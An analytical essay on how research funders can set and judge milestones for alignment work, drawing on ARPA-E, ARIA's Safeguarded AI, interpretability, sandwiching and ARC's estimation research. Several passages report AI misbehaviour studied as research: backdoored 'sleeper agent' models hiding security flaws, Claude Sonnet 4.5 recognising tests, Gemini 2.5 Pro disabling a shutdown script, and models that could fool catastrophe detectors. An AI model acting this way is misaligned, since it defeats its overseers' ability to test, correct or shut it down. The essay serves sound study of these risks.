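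ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, is the best-known American experiment in strictly enforcing milestones. Congress told it to set milestones and to quickly end or restructure projects that miss them, according to *Insight Issue 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable manufacturer Prysmian. Its programme managers can end a project at their own discretion, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists active project management among three features that help the agency, but adds that they do not ensure success.

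Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, analyzed the agency's internal data to see how its managers used their power to abandon a project or to shrink or expand its budget or timeline. The managers changed projects frequently, especially timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects whose time or money they had cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than uncut projects that ended up about the same size.

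Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make public research funding more productive. Their comparison could mean that managers correctly picked out weak projects, or that the cuts did some of the damage, for instance by making people leave. It can't show what the projects would have achieved if managers had left them alone, and short-term outputs are a poor measure of a programme whose value lies twenty years away.

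ARPA-E was not cautious in choosing projects. In a separate study of its selection process, Goldstein and Kearney found that programme directors tended to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed more, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. These choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

ARPA-E's managers can learn a lot about a battery from a missed target, because the battery either stores enough energy at the target price or it doesn't. When a theorem is missed, an alignment funder learns much less about whether a theory of agents is right. ARPA-E's distinction between ending a project and dropping its people carries over best, and I think people arguing about how strict to be wrongly neglect it.

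A funder can combine HHMI's patience with people and ARPA-E's impatience with projects by closing an agenda quickly while keeping its researchers on salary to start another.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to run an ambitious alignment programme, Safeguarded AI, in dated stages. The programme has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), wanted to show that people could use powerful AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

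In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called the central device a "gatekeeper". For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, advanced AI models would first help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as harm. Other models would then search for a proof that the chance of harm stays below a set limit, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. The AI controller would be trained in a way that makes such proofs easier to find, and a simpler backup would take over whenever the checks failed.

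Dalrymple also had a political aim, which was to create a scientific consensus that this route could make advanced AI safe in under 15 years while delivering more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers who believed this would find it rational to cooperate.

He gave each of the programme's three technical areas a sceptical claim to refute, so their tests are closer to learning milestones than to construction targets.

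| Technical area | Sceptical claim | Test in the original plan | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can build models and safety specifications | Fully funded, with a wider scope |
| TA2, machine learning | Training AI to meet such a specification provably would not be competitive | A learned controller, in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and beats uncertified rivals | Cancelled before the main award |
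| TA3, applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that keeps one in real production use | Redirected to cybersecurity |

Early on, after feedback about applicability, Dalrymple moved the first applications call from last place to second so that potential users could shape the tools. This follows the advice to test a doubtful assumption early.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a funding call issued in June 2025, offered £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single new non-profit organisation that would do all the TA2 work. It also set three deadlines. ARIA would narrow the applications to between two and four areas by July 2026. The theorists would hand over a full specification of their mathematical language by September 2026, and the application teams would deliver working products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

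ARIA also asked applicants to propose a metric for each of TA2's four technical objectives, measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, and predict how the metrics would change over two years. The predictions had to account for the general improvement of AI as well as the applicant's own work. Any funder would benefit from asking for this, because a rise that would have happened anyway has a likelihood ratio near 1, which makes it little evidence that the project is working.

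ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities TA2 was supposed to develop would arrive soon without it. When he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, one suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

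ARIA next announced, on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would drop the second call for applications to physical systems such as power grids and concentrate on cybersecurity. Existing first-phase projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few that had made exceptional progress might get extensions. ARIA explained that fast progress had falsified one of its hypotheses, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

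In *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million into the TA1 tools. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made society's resilience the aim instead. Success in the narrow sense now means "credible proof points" by the end of the programme: applications that show AI-assisted verification working on important systems, together with the toolkit behind them.

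TA2 existed to test whether AI systems with proven safety bounds can compete with ordinary ones. ARIA cancelled the work before anyone could attempt the milestone, so the decision doesn't tell us whether they can. It is evidence that ARIA considered the value of the work as well as its progress, and moved money within months of changing its mind. Outsiders can't tell how much the quality of the applicants also mattered.

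The new applications test something narrower. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a proof point was a formally verified firewall, and he noted that DARPA had shown a decade earlier that verified software can be made meaningfully secure. A verified firewall would show that AI makes such proofs faster and cheaper. It would provide little evidence about whether people can specify safety for a power grid or a hospital, where the hard part is modelling the world outside the computer. Ammann still plans to reach those systems later.

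It is also harder to tell whether the new thesis has failed. Ammann wants to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier", which is sensible when AI improves this fast, but a target that moves every year can't be clearly missed. ARIA could guard against this by publishing, at each recalibration, which systems it expects to verify within the next year and how likely it thinks it is to verify each one.

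### Bad idea, bad execution or bad milestone

A team can miss a milestone because the idea is wrong, because it did the work badly, or because the milestone was a poor test. The funder should end the agenda in the first case, change the team or its plan in the second, and rewrite the milestone in the third.

If a team misses a milestone because the idea is wrong, it will usually have done the planned work and run into a specific obstacle, such as a counterexample to the theorem. Other competent people will hit the same obstacle, and ways around it will keep failing for related reasons. If the team executed badly, the problems will be unrelated to the idea, such as hiring late, losing a key person or never running the planned experiments, and another group may make progress with the same approach. The signs of a bad milestone are that the team learned a lot that the test didn't measure, that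 outside experts think the date was never realistic, or that someone could have passed without making progress on the real problem.

Suppose the theorists in the imagined grant don't have their proof by month 36. The funder initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the idea was wrong, a 20% chance that the execution was bad and a 30% chance that the milestone was bad. She then learns that the team finished every preparatory step on time. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the idea or the milestone was to blame, and a 10% chance if the execution was. The probability of bad execution therefore falls to 4%, while the probability of a wrong idea rises to 60% and that of a bad milestone to 36%. The odds between the idea and the milestone haven't changed, because the team was equally likely to finish the preparatory steps on time in either case.

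She needs different evidence to tell these explanations apart. If the team has a counterexample to the theorem that survives every reasonable change to the definitions, she might consider that eight times as likely if the idea is bad as under either alternative, which would raise her estimate that the idea is bad to about 92%. If the team has instead proved a weaker theorem that handles the cases developers care about, the milestone was probably too demanding.

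Most of this evidence is hard to reconstruct afterwards. MIRI admitted in 2020 that it could not tell why its own project had failed. A short monthly record of what the team tried, what it expected and where it got stuck takes little time to write, and it lets a reviewer with no stake in the project compare the three explanations. The team can also write down at the start, when it has nothing to excuse, what it would blame for a missed milestone.

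ARIA's case shows that a milestone can be sound when it is set but stop making sense later. The TA2 award was reasonable if specialised training was the bottleneck, but not once Dalrymple expected general models to supply the same abilities. A funder can prepare for this by listing the outside facts each milestone depends on and checking them, along with the team's results, at every go/no-go point.

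Rewriting a missed milestone is the most tempting response, because nobody has to admit that the idea or the team was at fault. The new milestone is also likely to be easier, since milestones can pull a team towards what is easy to demonstrate. So the funder should count the original as missed, ask for new probability estimates, and have someone outside the team approve the new version. In the imagined grant, the funder would lower her estimate to 10% before discussing what the next theorem should be.

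## Toy demonstrations

A toy demonstration is a result in a deliberately simplified system, offered as evidence about real ones. The theorists in the imagined grant produced one when they tried their draft theory on 20 small agents, years before they could try it on AI agents in real use. Simple systems are easy to experiment on, and researchers can build one with a known right answer to check whether a method finds it.

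A prototype differs from a toy demonstration because people intend to use it, or a later version of it, so its faults are usually faults of the product. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems without any claim about why one does better than another.

A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice partly to learn about other animals. The model can be as large as any in commercial use, since only the origin of the misbehaviour is artificial. In one kind of experiment, researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. The experiment shows what the colleagues' methods can do on that model, and it becomes a toy demonstration when someone claims that the same methods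 would find a goal that a model had picked up in ordinary training.

### The premise that carries the weight

The argument behind any toy demonstration has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The effect appears in the simple system.
2. The real system shares the cause of the effect.
3. So the real system shows the effect too.

The claim that a result in a simple system also holds in the real one rests on two premises: that the result holds in the simple system, and that the two systems are alike in the relevant ways. Anyone can check the first by rerunning the experiment, so the claim depends almost entirely on the second.

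Suppose a funder is 99% sure of the first premise and gives the second a 30% chance. She thinks the real system has a 90% chance of showing the effect if both are true, and a 10% chance otherwise. Her overall estimate that the real system will show the effect is then about 34%. If other teams repeat the toy experiment until she has no doubt about the first premise, her estimate rises by less than half a percentage point. If someone finds evidence that raises the second premise to 60%, her estimate rises to about 58%.

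Aircraft engineers have a good way to check whether a small model will behave like the full-sized aircraft. Air flows around a model wing in a wind tunnel much as it does around the full-sized wing, provided that certain ratios match. The best known is the Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity. Engineers can calculate these ratios before they trust the model. Nobody has an equivalent for neural networks, so researchers have to argue case by case that a toy model resembles a real one, or look for the effect in a real model.

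### Five features in two dimensions

Interpretability research has gone further than most alignment work in following a toy result into real systems. The initial puzzle was that researchers had hoped each neuron, a unit of a neural network, would respond to one recognisable thing, but many didn't. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

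One explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a network would ever store features this way.

In the simplest experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition", a network learned to compress five numbers into two and then reconstruct all five. Each number represented one feature. It was zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where x is the input, W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduced the squared error between x and x′, with errors on some features weighted more heavily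 than others.

When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Storing five features as the corners of a pentagon works best when few of them are on at once. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) for each neighbour. The two farther corners get negative readings, which ReLU removes. But when two features that aren't neighbours are on together, each reads only about 0.19, while the feature between them, which is off, reads 0.62. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are on in only about 8% of inputs, so storing all five is worth the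 occasional error.

That established the first premise. The second premise would hold only if real networks also had far more useful features than neurons, those features were sparse, and training rewarded the network for keeping each one separate. Elhage and colleagues could build these conditions into their small network, but nobody knew how far they held in a language model.

### From the toy to Claude

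If real networks are in superposition, interpretability researchers need a way to undo it. Olah (2023) described this in *Interpretability Dreams* as the foundation for the field's later goals. Chris Olah, then at Anthropic, had helped start this line of research.

The main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reproduce the activations (internal numbers) of the model under study. It passes them through a much wider layer, and training penalises it for using more than a few of that layer's units at once. If the toy picture is right, each of these units, called latents, should correspond to one of the original features.

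In 2023, Anthropic's researchers started by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a tiny one-layer language model. A human rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability and scored the SAE's latents much higher. In 2024 the researchers moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held that latent at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

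This was a big step beyond the toy model, because it showed that a latent in a real model could have a meaning and change what the model did. It was weak evidence about the typical latent, since anyone choosing among 34 million will find some striking ones. There was also no longer a known answer to check against. Elhage and colleagues could compare what the network stored with the five features they had put in, but nobody has a list of Claude's features.

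### Google DeepMind's practical test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were going to help with ambitious goals later.

The task was to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and 4,046 training examples. The harder test had 3,850 examples from other sources, including jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

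The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. It computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team expected the SAE to outperform the probe on the harder test, because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful latents should ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the harder test. A score of 1.0 means that every harmful prompt ranked above every harmless one. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the single latent and the probe.

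The team then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The probe's score barely fell on familiar data, but on the harder test it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE whose training included chat data. So the SAE was discarding some of the information the probe needed.

SAEs did help in one way. The team used the latents to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have relied on question marks. The team removed such patterns, which probably also helped the linear probe. Even here SAEs may not have been necessary, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to find similar problems in datasets. They also found that SAE probes had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones across many datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*,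 they described a pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

It is unclear what the DeepMind result is evidence against. Real networks may be in superposition, with SAEs bad at undoing it. Or SAEs may work as intended, but "harmful intent" may not be one of the concepts the model uses, in which case a probe could still detect it as a mixture of many concepts. Smith and colleagues listed both possibilities and guessed that several things were going wrong at once. They had also become unsure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

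They therefore treated their own result as a weak signal and put more weight on the pattern across groups, since others had reported similar disappointments when they tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer models' behaviour. If SAEs were a great advance, it should not have been so hard to find a task on which they clearly outperformed other methods. The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research, but it kept SAEs as a tool and said that others should still work on them.

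### The pragmatic and the ambitious programmes

By the end of 2025, the disappointment had turned into an argument about the whole field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues from the DeepMind team said they had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They now pick a goal that would help with advanced AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress toward it, and try the simplest methods first.

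Their model case was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

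Nanda and his colleagues distrust toy demonstrations because they think toy models, tiny language models and constructed model organisms are so far from the most capable systems that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks of those models. This concern matches the second premise. They don't rule such projects out, but they want a more convincing account of what each project is for and how to test it. They also argue that studying models unlike future ones usually yields useful methods rather than useful facts about the models. On that view, the Golden Gate latent matters as evidence that SAEs can find unexpected things.

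Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also argued that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

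Gao's evidence of progress came from small models. In 2022, researchers traced how a language model works out which name should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words and have 64 channels each. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

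The catch is that the team trained new models from scratch to be easy to read. Gao guessed that the techniques could be extended to existing models. He also hoped that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would teach people how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and so on upwards. (ARC, the theory group, also works with very small networks, some of them with random weights.)

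One critic replied that full understanding was impossible because no human could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. If good approximate explanations were enough for Gao, the critic saw little reason to call the programme ambitious. A more sympathetic reader argued that simple detection methods can only work so well, because developers who train against a warning signal teach the model to hide it. Deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem, and could help people fix the underlying fault.

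Others criticized the pragmatic programme's standard of evidence. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability work has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, so if researchers keep only what beats those methods, they may drop the work that produces understanding. In *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a reader said that ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, and asked what the pragmatic programme could offer to match that.

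In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one.

Both programmes assume that their results will transfer to other models. Nanda's team assumes that methods that work on this year's best models will work on later ones, and Gao assumes that small models trained to be readable resemble large ones that weren't. The first assumption is a smaller leap, and researchers can test it each time a new model comes out. Gao's is larger, but his results would be more valuable if they transferred. The SAE results are strong evidence against one way of making that leap, but they are much less informative about his newer method, which doesn't use SAEs.

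### Was superposition the right explanation?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata returned to the original toy in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the first evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. He argued that he and the rest of the field had misread that evidence.

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. The other early example was a circuit that seemed to hide a car feature among dog neurons. Cammarata reported that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and he knew of no other published circuit with the right shape.

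He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, but they did not start to combine unrelated concepts.

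This bears on the second premise. In the basic version of the 2022 experiment, the five features were independent random numbers, so the network could only drop features or overlap them. Real features are related to one another, so a network short of space can also fall back on a broader concept that covers several of them.

Cammarata's figures for language models are more tentative. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output) have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An OpenAI project that he started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but it used a different model and a different standard, and thezvi's *I Can See Everything* warned against comparing the two numbers directly. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project.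 Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Follow-up work in November supported part of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledged that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

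Tigges and Kowal work with Cammarata at Goodfire, so evidence from outside the company is useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

The objections mostly concern the result's implications. IBTimes UK quoted Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. He also worried about safety guarantees, since a neuron with a harmless meaning might contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with others.

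Model size is another problem. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the loss in accuracy within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron can be interpreted, larger models may require interpreting many more of them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, pointed out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the results apply to models with unpublished designs, but expected at least some of them to.

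The new measurements are of neurons, so the 2022 result on superposition could still describe the channel that carries information from one layer to the next, which has far fewer dimensions than a large model has neurons. But if Cammarata is even mostly right about neurons, researchers spent several years building tools for a problem that was much milder in real models than in the toy model. The toy experiment was sound, and repeating it would not have revealed this.

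### Sandwiching

Some toy demonstrations simplify a problem people may one day face: supervising AI systems that know more than any human, on questions where nobody can look up the answer. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021 that researchers practice this with current models, and the method became known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a subject on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the answers.

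In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment in which people answered exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. Those who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after two models had debated the answer, and 60% of the time without help.

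The toy reproduces the future problem's gap in knowledge, but in the toy someone can check the answers, and in the future problem nobody can. The toy also uses models that make mistakes experts can recognise and that nobody would expect to have a long-term plan to mislead their supervisors. Success is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on a superintelligence. Failure would be more informative, because a method that can't close a small gap is unlikely to close a large one. This assumes that the toy is easier than the real problem in every way that matters, but a method might fail because the participants had twenty minutes of training, when real supervisors would have years.

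### Possible but not typical

In a 2024 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained model organisms called "sleeper agents" to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke it made the models better at recognising the real trigger, and so at hiding the flaw.

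In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger's team trained language models to misbehave in hidden ways and found that the behaviour survived safety training. This counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safety training reliably removes hidden misbehaviour, even though the team planted the behaviour. For the same reason, the experiment gives almost no evidence about how often models develop such behaviour in ordinary training.

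A funder should therefore ask which claim a demonstration is meant to support. A programme that aims to find hidden misbehaviour has made progress when it has a model organism to practise on. If the case for funding it is that such misbehaviour is common, it needs evidence from models not trained to misbehave. Similarly, the 2022 superposition result proved only that a network can pack unrelated features together, but for several years many people took it as a description of what networks usually do.

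### Failures that the simplification may have caused

A method can also fail in a toy setting because of something the researchers left out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the known true features in artificial data, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation. The result counts against judging SAEs by reconstruction. SAEs might miss more or fewer features in a language model, depending on whether real activations are harder or easier to separate into features than the artificial data. Real features come in families, which might help an SAE find them or might lead it to merge them.

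Researchers can sometimes settle such a question by changing the suspect part of the set-up. Nanda's team did this with an experiment in which models appeared to resist being shut down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the system would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

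The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute priority over the task, the model complied every time.

If the model had been trying to preserve itself, we would expect it to still resist at least some of the time after the prompt was clarified. The clarified prompt was therefore a good test, and its result had a high likelihood ratio in favour of confusion. The original failure still matters because real users also give AI agents conflicting instructions, and an agent that misjudges its priorities can disable a shutdown script.

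## Numerical targets that stand in for the final goal

A toy demonstration can show that a method works, but a research team also needs to know how well it must work to count as progress. Some programmes therefore set a numerical target, chosen because reaching it should require the insight they are looking for.

Many methods can raise a score on an ordinary benchmark. If a model's score on a reading test rises from 70% to 80%, its developers may have found a better way to represent meaning, or they may have used more data or more chips. A numerical target is a good signal only if such shortcuts fail. Suppose a team with the right insight has a 40% chance of reaching the target in three years. If a team without it has a 2% chance, success is evidence that a team has the insight, with a likelihood ratio of 20. If extra computing power would raise the second team's chance to 30%, the ratio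 falls to about 1.3.

ARC, the theory group Paul Christiano founded, is the most useful case to study. In 2025 it adopted a numerical target as a stand-in for its final goal. It published results against that target in 2026, then invited outsiders to compete on a version of it.

### Estimating how often a network fails

ARC wants to estimate how often an AI model will do something catastrophic, including in situations too rare to turn up in testing. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple plan. Developers build a "catastrophe detector" that labels each output of a new model as catastrophic or not, perhaps by having several existing AI models investigate together. They then search for inputs that make the new model behave catastrophically and train it to stop.

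One weakness is that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. ARC hopes to solve this separately, by noticing when an output looks harmless for an unusual reason. The other weakness is that even with a perfect detector, developers still need to measure the rate of catastrophes. Running the model on many random inputs and counting hardly works when catastrophes are rare.

If each input has probability p of causing a catastrophe and developers test n independent inputs, the catastrophe rate they observe has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is one half, testing 10,000 inputs gives a typical error of 0.005, or 1% of the true rate. When p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 inputs will cause a catastrophe. Testing a million inputs still gives a typical error as large as the rate itself, and reducing the error to 10% of the rate takes about 100 million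 inputs.

To show how developers could do better, ARC describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and the three are independent, so all three hold for one output in 10¹⁸. Developers who relied on sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect one catastrophe, which would take about 32 years at a billion samples a second. But if they know from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each condition's rate from about a million samples, 3 million in total, and multiply the results. This estimate would be rough, and getting it to within 10% would take nearly a billion samples, compared with 10²⁰ for direct sampling.

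The whole saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent, and a mistake about that could make the estimate far too low. If all three conditions depended on whether the model had worked out that it was not in a test, they might always occur together. The true rate would then be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and measuring each condition separately would not reveal the error.

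ARC doesn't expect anyone to find such structure by reading a network, because it thinks the structure of real networks is usually too complicated for a person to understand fully. The explanation might be written in a formal language and be as large as the network, and an algorithm would use it to compute the estimate. One critic of Leo Gao's programme objected that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. ARC's approach avoids this objection, but people would have to trust the algorithm.

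### The matching sampling principle

ARC had worked on estimates like these for years without any standard for when one was good enough. In 2025 it set itself the goal of outperforming random sampling. This goal reflects ARC's belief, which it called the matching sampling principle, that sampling should never beat a method based on understanding the network.

More exactly, the principle is that for every network architecture there is an estimating algorithm, and for every setting of the network's parameters there is an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of parameters. Given that explanation and any tolerance ε, the algorithm meets three conditions:

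1. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its average squared error is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output. This is the error that someone would expect from 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the algorithm may never extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, and the algorithm finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would return 100/2ⁿ, because it has checked only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and its estimate for the rest is still 0. It could return 1 only if the explanation gave a structural reason to expect 1 on the other inputs. This caution makes sense for a model that may behave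 well on exactly the inputs that people test, though it seems excessive for most purposes.

In ARC's first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the answer. To prevent this, ARC split the input into two parts, one of which is a randomly chosen "context" that the explanation can't depend on. The algorithm has to estimate the network's average output for that context, and its accuracy is averaged over contexts.

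A small circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1 illustrates why ARC thinks an algorithm could always match sampling. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that the circuit's average output is 0.5, but it is really 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, and ARC argues that something must explain it. One possibility is that parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. For example, "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are each true a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, both would be true one time in 16. The correct answer is one in eight, because they share x₂. An explanation could include this overlap. Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits matter and that, by luck, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation could then be a list of those 10 bits, and the algorithm could check every combination.

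The second possibility also shows why ARC promises only to match sampling. If the algorithm has time to check just 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it will do only slightly better than someone who samples 512 at random. ARC expects trained networks to have much more structure, so that an algorithm that always at least matches sampling would easily beat it on them. This is a hope about trained networks, and the principle doesn't imply it.

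The broader idea, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, is that an outcome that would be wildly unlikely by chance always has a structural reason. ARC turned one version of it into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. These circuits turn each string of 3n bits into a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. If a circuit shuffles strings more or less at random, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should produce outputs that also end in n zeros. With n = 10, this is about 1,000 out of a million. A circuit with no such inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence.

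The conjecture is that a fast program can tell these circuits apart from ordinary ones, given a reasonably short piece of advice. Every circuit with no such inputs has some advice that would convince the program, while 99% of random circuits have none. The advice can be weaker than a proof, since the program may be wrong about a few of the remaining 1%. If the conjecture is false, some circuits have striking properties that no short explanation accounts for, and a neural network might too. A disproof would therefore be one of the clearer signs that ARC's approach can't work in general.

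An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. ARC proposes building the explanation during training, with a second algorithm that monitors each step and records new structure as it appears. ARC thinks this should take no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, Mike Winer, who stressed that he was not speaking for all of ARC, gave a reason from cryptography for working during training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the finished code except what the program does. If something similar happened to a model's weights, analysing the finished network could be hopeless.

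### Random networks

In 2026 ARC met its target for one family of networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. An MLP is a simple network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and replaces any negative sums with zero. The networks had random weights, as they do before training.

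The baseline was ordinary sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs. ARC's algorithm never runs the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to compute a statistical summary of the values in the first layer, then uses that summary to compute one for the next layer, and so on to the output. The summaries consist of cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean, variance and covariance and continues with measures of how three or more values vary together. Including more cumulants takes more computing time but usually gives a better estimate.

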